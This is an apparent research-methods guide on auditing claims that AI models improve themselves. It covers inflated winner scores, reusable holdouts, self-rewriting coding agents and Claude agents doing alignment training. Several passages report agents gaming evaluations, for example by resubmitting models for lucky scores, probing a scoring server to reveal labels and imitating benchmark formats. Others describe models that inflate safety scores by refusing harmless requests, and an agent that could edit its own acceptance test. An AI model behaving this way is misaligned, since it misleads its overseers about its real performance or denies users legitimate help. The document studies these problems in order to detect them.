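1. Evaluate the untrained model repeatedly, with at least 128 answers per problem. Xu and colleagues needed nine evaluations before their estimate of false expansion (with two correct answers required) stayed within 2 points of the final 5.8%. With four, it ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four they used.
2. Use hard problems to look for gains and problems of medium difficulty to look for losses. Include both pool problems and fresh ones, since a problem gained only in the pool may simply be memorized.
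3. Train with at least three seeds, and evaluate every resulting model on the same problems with the same settings. Record how many answers the token limit cuts off.
4. Test each problem against the pooled baseline, then run the same test on the frozen evaluations to see how many false alarms it produces.
5. Report gains separately for problems that the untrained model never, rarely and often solved, and report losses next to them.

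Sampling answers accounts for most of the cost. The whole *Phantom Gains* study cost about $3,200, and 13% of that went to the frozen evaluations, test construction and safety questions.

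## Correct for choosing the best version on the same test

The checks so far compare one finished model with its starting point, but developers often choose that model from several versions by its test score, as in the STaR and island-puzzle experiments. The winning score is then too high, even if no version trained on a test item. The same happens when they choose among prompts, or among versions of an agent (a program that lets a language model use tools and work in several steps).

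### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer scores 150 candidates on a test of 200 items, and each candidate would get exactly 50% right on an unlimited supply of such items. (Testing 150 candidates is realistic, since the winning methods from the automated alignment researchers in the next section were the best of about 150.) Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points.

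If the errors are independent, the highest of 150 scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the truth. The developer would therefore report about 59%, and anyone who retested the winner on new items would get about 50%. The table gives this expected excess, in points, for other cases:

| Equally good candidates | 60 items | 200 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
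| 150 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 20.9 | 11.5 | 1.6 |

The size of the test matters more than the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the excess.

The candidates' errors are rarely independent, which makes the excess smaller. All the candidates answer the same items, so the luck of an easy or hard set cancels out when they are compared. Candidates from one loop also share most of their weights or code, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this similarity as a reason why reused tests remain more reliable than expected. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 the 9.4 points become 4.7, and at r = 0.9 they become 3.0.

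Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also improves true accuracy if the candidates really differ. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the measurement error. The winner of 150 will then score about 13 points above the average candidate, and about half of that lead will be real. The developer's only mistake was to report the winning score, since the choice itself was right.

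### Feedback makes the problem worse

The calculation above assumes that the developer prepares all 150 candidates before seeing any scores. A loop that uses each score to design the next candidate can overfit much faster.

A participant who knows nothing about a subject can score about 75% on a test of 200 yes-or-no questions if they can see their scores on repeated attempts. They submit 150 sets of random answers, reverse all the answers in each set that scored below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote among the 150 sets. This works because each score reveals a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines it. The same participant would still get 50% on new questions.

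*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a *reusable holdout* to limit this leak. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can access the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. The program compares each model's average scores on the two sets. If the averages are close, it reports only that. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

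The number of models Thresholdout can check this way grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of the number of items. The guarantee assumes that all the data are independent draws from one source. Thresholdout suits self-training poorly because models often improve more on their prompt pool than on fresh prompts, so it would detect overfitting in round after round and reach its limit on how many times it can do so.

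*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler mechanism for competition leaderboards. It reveals a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Participants therefore never see small differences due to luck. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 50%, a submission that scores 54% is reported as 50%, and one that scores 57% is reported as 55%.

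Suppose participants make k submissions to a test with n items. Under the Ladder, the largest possible error in the best score grows with the cube root of (log k) ÷ n. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with √k. Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes that the items are drawn independently from one source. It also protects only the best score so far and assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises in a search that runs many parallel branches, each with its own record of the best score, because each branch acts as a separate account.

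Worst-case guarantees like these are of little use on small benchmarks. For 150 submissions and 95% confidence, the Ladder's formula bounds the error in the best score at about 58 points on a 200-item test and about 15 points on a 10,000-item test. The actual error will usually be far smaller. An auditor can still apply the principle behind both methods, which is to reveal as little as possible about each held-out result.

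### Why reuse did less harm than feared

Researchers have tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a large public benchmark, in thousands of papers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two 2019 studies that checked whether this kind of reuse had caused overfitting. Recht and colleagues collected new images and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order on them. Roelofs and colleagues found that public scores on Kaggle, a competition website, predicted the ranking on hidden data well. Their study covered about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) also found little overfitting in six forecasting contests. It suggests that the public leaderboard may have helped, since a drop in a participant's score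 there warned them that they had overfitted their own validation data.

Automated search on agent benchmarks may be less safe, partly because the test sets are smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items, whereas the agents below were mostly scored on 50 to 200 tasks. In the table above, the excess is about 1 point with ten thousand items and 9 points or more with 50 to 200.

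The older studies also mainly tested whether models keep their ranking. If every team has tuned its model on the same test, all the scores may be too high by a similar amount, and the ranking can stay the same. A claim of self-improvement compares a winner chosen from many candidates with a starting model that nobody chose for its score, so only the winner's score is inflated. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) similarly calls a comparison unfair if only one of the models was tuned on the test set, and says that no earlier study had isolated what happens when all of them are.

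The closest evidence on automated search is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that search for good training settings and found overfitting of this kind in about 40% of runs.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical results that reusing a test does less harm when each question has many possible answers. This is a point in favour of agent benchmarks, where tasks such as fixing a software bug can't be solved by a majority vote over random answers. But self-modifying agents often read detailed logs of their failed attempts, which contain far more information about the tasks than a score does.

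### The capacity condition

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer depends on the system's *capacity*, the largest number of examples that its family of models can fit whatever the labels are. For example, a degree-9 polynomial classifier can fit any labelling of ten points on a line. If an agent may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, it will eventually be able to fit any finite set of data, and a good fit will no longer be evidence that it has learned anything.

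They prove that learning is possible for every source of data if and only if the whole set of models the agent could reach under its own rules has finite capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the set can have a much larger capacity than any model in it.

From this they derive a rule with two gates. The agent may accept a change only if the new model belongs to a family of limited capacity K, fixed in advance, and if

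fall in validation error ≥ 2ε + τ, where ε is roughly √((K + log(1/δ)) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of validation items, δ is the accepted risk of failure, and τ is the real improvement the developer wants from each change. The developer can test any number of changes on the same validation set if nobody used it to choose the family, the capacity limit or the thresholds. Otherwise the developer needs a fresh set or a reusable holdout.

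The required margins are large. With K = 10, a 5% risk and a constant of 1 in the formula for ε, a change would have to cut validation error by 51 percentage points on 200 items, or about 7 on 10,000. For an agent that writes code, limiting the program's length satisfies the capacity condition, because b bits can encode at most 2^b programs, which limits the family's capacity to b. But 10 kilobytes of code is 80,000 bits, far too many for a few hundred tasks. The theory therefore can't establish whether the agents below generalized or overfitted. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern networks often generalize much better than worst-case bounds predict.

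The rule also works only if the agent can't weaken it. If the agent can edit its own acceptance test, doing so may be the easiest way to get a change accepted.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program while its language model stays the same. In each of 80 rounds, the agent picks a version to modify from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores, then reads the logs of that version's attempts and writes a new feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own attempt with another version's, before each change.

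All three used Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in several languages, and two of them also used SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in Python projects:

| System | Tasks that guided the search | Score on them | Other tasks | Score on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 | 20.0% to 50.0% | Polyglot | 14.2% to 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 50 | 14.0% to 38.0% | All of Polyglot | 14.2% to 30.7% |
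| | | | SWE-bench | 20.0% to 24.5% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot, 50 | 14.0% to 34.0% | All of Polyglot | 8.4% to 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 | 50.8% to 93.2% | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% to 26.7% |
| | | | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% to 55.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 | 68.3% to 78.3% | – | – |

The scores on "all of Polyglot" include the search tasks, so they overstate the gain on the other exercises. If the Darwin Gödel Machine did equally well on the 50 search tasks both times, it went from 25 to 50 correct on the remaining 175, a gain of 14 points, compared with 24 on the search tasks. The best of 80 candidates on a 50-task test could easily score 10 points too high by luck, so selection alone may explain the difference. The same subtraction for Hyperagents gives gains of about 18 points on the remaining tasks and 20 on the search tasks. This estimate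 is rough because the published figures are medians of five runs, but it suggests that most of the gain carried over to new exercises.

The results across benchmarks are less consistent. The Darwin Gödel Machine that evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that evolved on Polyglot. The one that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or 9 tasks if the test used 200. Zhang and colleagues take the two results together as evidence of general skill. The 14.7-point gain supports this well, but the 4.5-point gain is about the size of its standard error.

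They also ran the agent that evolved on SWE-bench with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. This shows that the changes weren't tied to the quirks of one model, but they may have been tied to the tasks, because the test used the same 200 tasks as the original search. The Mendel Gödel Machine's tests with other models on SWE-bench Verified have the same limitation.

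The Mendel Gödel Machine paper gives the clearest warning against relying on search scores. An earlier method, HGM, started from the same agent as the Mendel Gödel Machine and gained 27.1 points on the Polyglot tasks used for the search, but it lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on those two tests, so its improvement transferred at least partly. But its percentages are consistent with subsets of 60 tasks, which would make these gains 6 and 8 tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

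*Hyperagents* has the best design of the three for its tasks outside coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. The researchers used separate papers for training, validation and testing, and the test score rose from 0% to 71%. The 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. An existing reviewing agent scored 63%, within the new agent's 95% interval of 59% to 75%. In the other task, the agent designs rewards for training a simulated robot. It practised on making the robot walk forward and was tested on raising the robot's body as high as possible. Its test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from rewarding height directly. This is good evidence of transfer between tasks, although the first agent's score was low partly because some of its rewards didn't run.

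### What selecting by held-out tasks changes

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) tested the effect of a validation set. The agent rewrites its own instructions after reading its successes and failures on a set of search tasks. It then tries the new instructions on separate validation tasks and saves them as the best version only if they score strictly higher than the previous best. If no version beats the original agent, the method returns the original.

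On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, they ran the loop with and without this gate:

| Version | Score used for selection | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 63.6% |
| Selected on the search tasks | 100% | 66.7% |
| Selected on validation tasks | – | 67.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues call this severe overfitting, which is true of the 100% result. But the gate raised the test score by only 0.6 points. Its main benefit in this experiment was an accurate estimate of the gain. Without it, a developer would have reported a gain of about 36 points when the real gain was 3.

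The gate mattered more on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Every rewrite lowered the validation score, so the loop kept the original agent. A rival method with no gate scored 0.136, compared with 0.429 for the original agent. But the two methods also write their notes differently, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

A system can overfit a validation set too. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the best validation score rose from 20% to 36% over the rounds. But the final agent did no better on the test than the original agent, scoring 40.0% compared with 41.7%.

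*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) traces this problem step by step in a loop that edited the instructions of a model that answers questions about long chat histories. The loop searched on 50 questions and accepted an edit if accuracy on 100 others did not fall. Across five runs with different splits, it wrote 44 candidate edits. Sixteen were tested on the 100 questions, and 14 passed. This high pass rate is unsurprising, because an edit that does nothing will pass at least half the time under this rule.

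In the run that accepted the most edits, the scores on the 100 questions after five successive changes to the instructions were +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points relative to the original. Nakajima reported the final 1-point gain rather than the 9-point peak, reasoning that picking the best step would be selecting on the outcome. The other four runs ended 5 to 10 points ahead, but those gains were measured on the same 100 questions used to approve each edit. Nakajima therefore proposes a higher threshold, a rule that stops the loop when gains level off, and a third set of questions not used in any earlier step.

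### How to divide the tasks

1. Before the loop starts, divide the tasks into a search set, a validation set and a test set. Keep related tasks together, such as all the bugs from one software project.
2. Let the loop see everything about the search set, including scores, logs and failed attempts.
3. Use the validation set to decide which version to keep. Tell the loop only whether it accepted a change, and require a margin larger than the noise between repeated tests of the same version. Record how many candidates it scored.
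4. Choose one version and write down its settings. Then open the test set once, and run the starting version and the chosen version on the same tasks. If a quarter of the tasks change between right and wrong, the gain has a standard error of about 0.5 ÷ √n, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes around 400 tasks.
5. If anyone changes the system after seeing the result, treat the test set as a validation set from then on. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve for this reason.

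Many published claims have no untouched test set. In those cases, the auditor can ask how many candidates the developers scored and retest the winner on new tasks. If there are no new tasks, the auditor can run the starting version on the old ones as many times as there were candidates and use its best score as the baseline. This corrects for most of the advantage from lucky answers, but not for what the loop learned about those particular tasks, so even a clear lead over this baseline may hold only on those tasks or on other tasks from the same source.

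## Test claims of improved alignment

Self-training can aim to improve a model's alignment, which means making it better behaved instead of more capable, for instance more honest or harder to trick into helping with a crime. The earlier checks still apply, but they assume that an auditor can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often the hardest part of testing behaviour.

### Why alignment is harder to score than mathematics

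Many questions about behaviour have no answer key. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used training set in which GPT-4 scored each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Many developers train on a simplified version that only labels one answer as chosen and another as rejected. As *Helpful or Safe?* points out, this labelling forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict.

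Asking people which answer they prefer doesn't settle whether alignment has improved. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two answers. The model's score for following instructions rose from 44.2 to about 51, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes.

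When there is no answer key, researchers usually have another language model grade the answers. If that judge is biased, asking more questions won't average the bias out. Good judges are also hard to identify. Ivison and colleagues compared two reward models, models trained to predict which of two answers is better. One scored much higher than the other on RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges (79.8 against 61.0), but the assistant trained with it averaged slightly lower on the full set of tests (61.6 against 62.2).

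A model can also look safer just by refusing more. If it refuses everything, it gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. XSTest guards against this by mixing 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them. Ivison and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unsafe prompts refused. For a model that always refuses, these are 200 ÷ 450 = 44% and 100%, which gives

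F1 = 2 × 0.44 × 1 ÷ (0.44 + 1) ≈ 0.62

Other kinds of good behaviour have similar shortcuts, and an auditor can test for each one:

| Intended behaviour | Shortcut that raises the score | Test that exposes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | Refusing more of everything | Harmless requests that look harmful |
| Doesn't give in to a mistaken user | Contradicting users by default | Cases where the user is right |
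| Admits uncertainty | Hedging every answer | Questions the model reliably gets right |
| Ignores instructions hidden in a document | Following fewer instructions | Legitimate instructions |
| Gives answers that a judge prefers | Writing longer answers | Comparisons of answers of similar length |

### A loop that grades itself

The last of these shortcuts may explain part of a well-known early result, the 2024 loop in which Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers. The first column shows the model after ordinary finetuning on human-written examples, before the loop started:

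| | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversations (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length, relative to the start | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
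| Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

In the first two rows of the table, GPT-4 was the judge and the answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results, since judges are known to give longer answers higher marks. Llama graded the training answers, Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 compared the finished models. If all three are biased toward long answers, the training reward and the test score will rise together as answers get longer, even if the answers get no better. A later version of AlpacaEval 2, which Ivison and colleagues used, adjusts win rates for length. The win rates in the table aren't adjusted, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain if they were.

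In a separate comparison on 256 prompts, Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if its verdicts disagreed. After two rounds, the model won 62.5% of these comparisons against a finetuned baseline and lost 9.8%. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the later versions. The gain is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of GPT-4, but people may also prefer longer answers.

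Scores on the three answer-key tests at the bottom of the table fell by 2.6 to 4.4 points. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training prompts had little to do with these tests, which is plausible. They also found no improvement in maths and logic on AlpacaEval and concluded that the loop mainly helps the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

They also argue that the model became a better judge, so each round would produce better training data for the next. But its agreement with human rankings rose by only 3.0 points over two rounds, on a test of 541 examples. Training on human-ranked examples before the loop had raised it by 13.6 points, from 65.1%. The wording of the grading instructions had an even larger effect, since agreement before that training was only 26.6% with differently worded instructions.

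Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as future work. Their results are evidence that the model's answers became more appealing, but don't show whether the model became safer.

### Truthfulness questions in the training data

Contamination affects alignment benchmarks too. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and Cui and colleagues included all its questions in the UltraFeedback training dataset to teach truthfulness. If a developer trains a model on UltraFeedback and then reports a higher TruthfulQA score, the gain is a G_pool, because the test questions were in the training data.

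A researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, posting as natolambert in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, warned that the overlap had probably inflated models' scores. Argilla, a company that develops training data, warned alongside its own results that the TruthfulQA scores of its model Notus (54.4%) and of a similar model, Zephyr (57.5%), were probably inaccurate.

The boost may have been small. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions, and separately on parts of the original:

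| Training data | Examples | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions | 60,908 | 69.3 |
| Only the TruthfulQA questions | 811 | 55.7 |
| Only questions with false premises | 2,339 | 60.8 |

The model gained 12.7 points without seeing the test questions, so contamination can't explain that gain. Training on the test questions alone didn't help. However, 811 examples is a small training set, and the same questions might help as part of a larger one. Comparing models trained on UltraFeedback with and without the test questions would show whether they do.

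*Skywork-Reward* (2024) compares reward models trained with and without prompts that might overlap with the RewardBench benchmark. The RewardBench team had warned the developers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might be affected. The developers removed those examples, retrained with the same settings, and got higher scores. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a score is too high, but it is a reason to retrain without the overlapping examples and compare the results.

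### Claude agents that train smaller models

The most extensive test of automated alignment training so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from a research programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train smaller models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so this is not a case of a model improving itself. But 74% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed used the smaller model's own outputs as training data, and the rules banned training on text from Claude or any larger model.

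Five agents worked on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent did the following:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote down a new method.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code for banned data.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks for that failure and returned only the scores.

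On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if any share is low. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 54% but the geometric mean is only 19%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the geometric mean is zero.

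Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods, along with a held-out benchmark for each failure that the agents never saw:

| Alignment failure | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices between points and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
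| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Short stories instead of letters and biographies |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
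| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Longer conversations built on false premises |

For each of the ten failures, the method that scored highest on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If training had no effect on held-out behaviour, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. For privacy and power seeking, though, the held-out problems came from a benchmark the agents had also tuned on, so those two results are closer to G_fresh than to G_other.

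The methods also worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, so they don't depend on one particular small model.

### What the Petri audits add

Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark as a validation set, to choose among the leading methods for each failure. Their test set was Petri, which they had not used to select methods. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

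The size of the improvement varied a lot. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the whole range of results, with 100 conversations each:

| Method's rank on the agents' benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

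On prompt injection, the winner's score fell by 6.6 of a possible 7.7 points, or 86%, which is close to the 79% on the benchmarks. On deception, it fell by only 1.8 of a possible 6.5 points, or 28%, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two scales don't measure the same thing, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable. But someone who saw only the result on the deception benchmarks would probably have expected a much more honest model.

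For both failures, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit as the winner. The later part of the search may therefore have improved benchmark scores more than behaviour. Chen and colleagues do not settle this, because four methods per failure are too few to tell.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the interviewer and the judge in these audits, and another Claude model designed the training. Models from one family may miss the same problems. An auditor could check for this by having people, or a model from another developer, grade a sample of the conversations. The sample would need to be large, since Xu and colleagues' refusal test gave results about 10 points apart when they repeated it on the same model.

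### When the agents tune on one benchmark

To test whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues also had one team work on prompt injection using only Open-Prompt-Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it. The agents had never seen the test examples, so they hadn't memorized them, but almost all of the gain was still specific to Open-Prompt-Injection.

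This was a single run, so they repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team saw its scores on only one of three benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453. The first column shows the gap closed by the median agent's best method:

| Benchmark used by the team | Median agent's best method | Accepted methods | Methods rejected for refusing too much |
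|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | – | – |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |

The researchers then tested each team's winner on the other two benchmarks and on how many harmless requests it answered. On average, these three scores changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some individual scores changed more, but the changes partly cancelled out because one score rose for each team and the other two fell. Still, the large gains on the teams' own benchmarks didn't carry over to these tests.

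The last two columns show how much a model can gain by refusing more. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, although the rules required at least 58%. Without that rule, the teams could have reported much larger safety gains for models that were nearly useless.

Refusals had the same effect in two week-long runs on larger models, where the agents worked on ten kinds of behaviour at once and used Petri audits as their score. In the GLM-4-32B run, the best accepted model scored 21.6 out of 100. Another model scored 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests, which was the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

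### What the capability check missed

To check whether the fixes damaged the small models, Chen and colleagues tested every method on 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a minimum word count. They rejected a method only if the 95% interval of its score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

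This rule can miss large losses. With 200 prompts and an accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points on either side of the score, so a score has to fall by about 12.7 points before the intervals separate. An ordinary test of the difference between the two scores would need a drop of only about 9 points, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison would usually need less.

IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods. They fell by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, and all five of those methods passed Chen and colleagues' check. GSM8K scores fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method, which had the largest alignment gain. Chen and colleagues say their check only rules out a collapse. The claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

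The loss also makes some of the alignment gains harder to interpret, because a model that follows fewer instructions of any kind will also follow fewer malicious ones. To distinguish better resistance to prompt injection from a general decline in following instructions, an auditor could put legitimate and malicious instructions into similar prompts and measure how often the model follows each.

### How much of this is self-improvement?

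Although most of the methods used the small model's own outputs, these outputs may not have been what made them work. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could do and compared the best results:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on existing public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary finetuning on any permitted data, including the model's own outputs | 4.5% |
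| The same, plus training the model to match a teacher's probabilities | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The "teacher" in the third row was a version of the same small model. When agents could use any method, the winner also adjusted the teacher's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. The training technique therefore seems to matter much more than the source of the text, although each row is only one run. Claude came up with the ideas for how to use the small model's text.

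The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases, an agent had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, which could produce the kind of source-specific gain an auditor is looking for. None of the flagged methods was among the reported winners.

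Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' methods scored higher on all seven failures the researchers worked on. As Chen and colleagues note, this comparison favours the agents, whose result is the best of about 150 attempts.

A final experiment came closer to Claude improving itself. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had tuned its data on the same audit, so the 65% is a validation score, and a fair comparison with the released model would need a different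 test.

### From small models to a production model

An earlier study shows how differently one method can perform on different tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The researchers measured

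performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (score with true labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on true labels. A result of 70% then recovers half of the gap.

The agents developed their methods on a task where the model predicts which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents recovered 0.97. The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on coding, still about twice as much as the best method tuned by people. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths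 and made the coding results worse.

The 0.97 is also a validation score, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some abused this by changing the answer to one test question at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

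Testing on problems from another source didn't always expose a shortcut. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on such patterns also did well on test problems from other sources, evidently because the patterns were present there too. An auditor who suspects a shortcut should therefore build a test where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, for example from problems where the most common answer is incorrect.

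Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think the method failed because it relies on the untrained model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak on the production data. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. If they are right, the method that recovered 0.97 has not yet been tested at this scale.

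## The evidence to require, with one published claim audited

An auditor should ask for more evidence when the developers make a stronger claim. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest. Each column adds to the requirements on its left, and an asterisk marks requirements that need no new training runs, as long as the developers saved their models.

| | Better on these prompts | Better on this benchmark | Better at this ability | Able to keep improving over rounds |
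|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | None, but true answers for the pool* | Fresh problems from the same source, filtered like the pool* | Two benchmarks from other sources, one in another format, plus problems newer than the model* | A test set that nobody opens until the last round* |
| Controls | The untrained model with its best prompt and settings*; its majority vote* | A frozen control*; a search of the pool for benchmark problems* | Training with random or format-only rewards; a partial-prompt test* | A loop with new prompts every round; a loop with true answers |
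| Training runs | One | Three | Three on each of two model families | Three, continued past the point where scores level off |
| Disclosures | Every graded answer*; passes over the pool* | Number of versions and settings scored* | Sources and cutoff dates of all training data* | Scores on fresh problems after every round* |
| Refuted if | The gain disappears against the best baseline | Fresh problems show no gain | Other sources and newer problems show no gain | Later rounds add nothing or lower accuracy |

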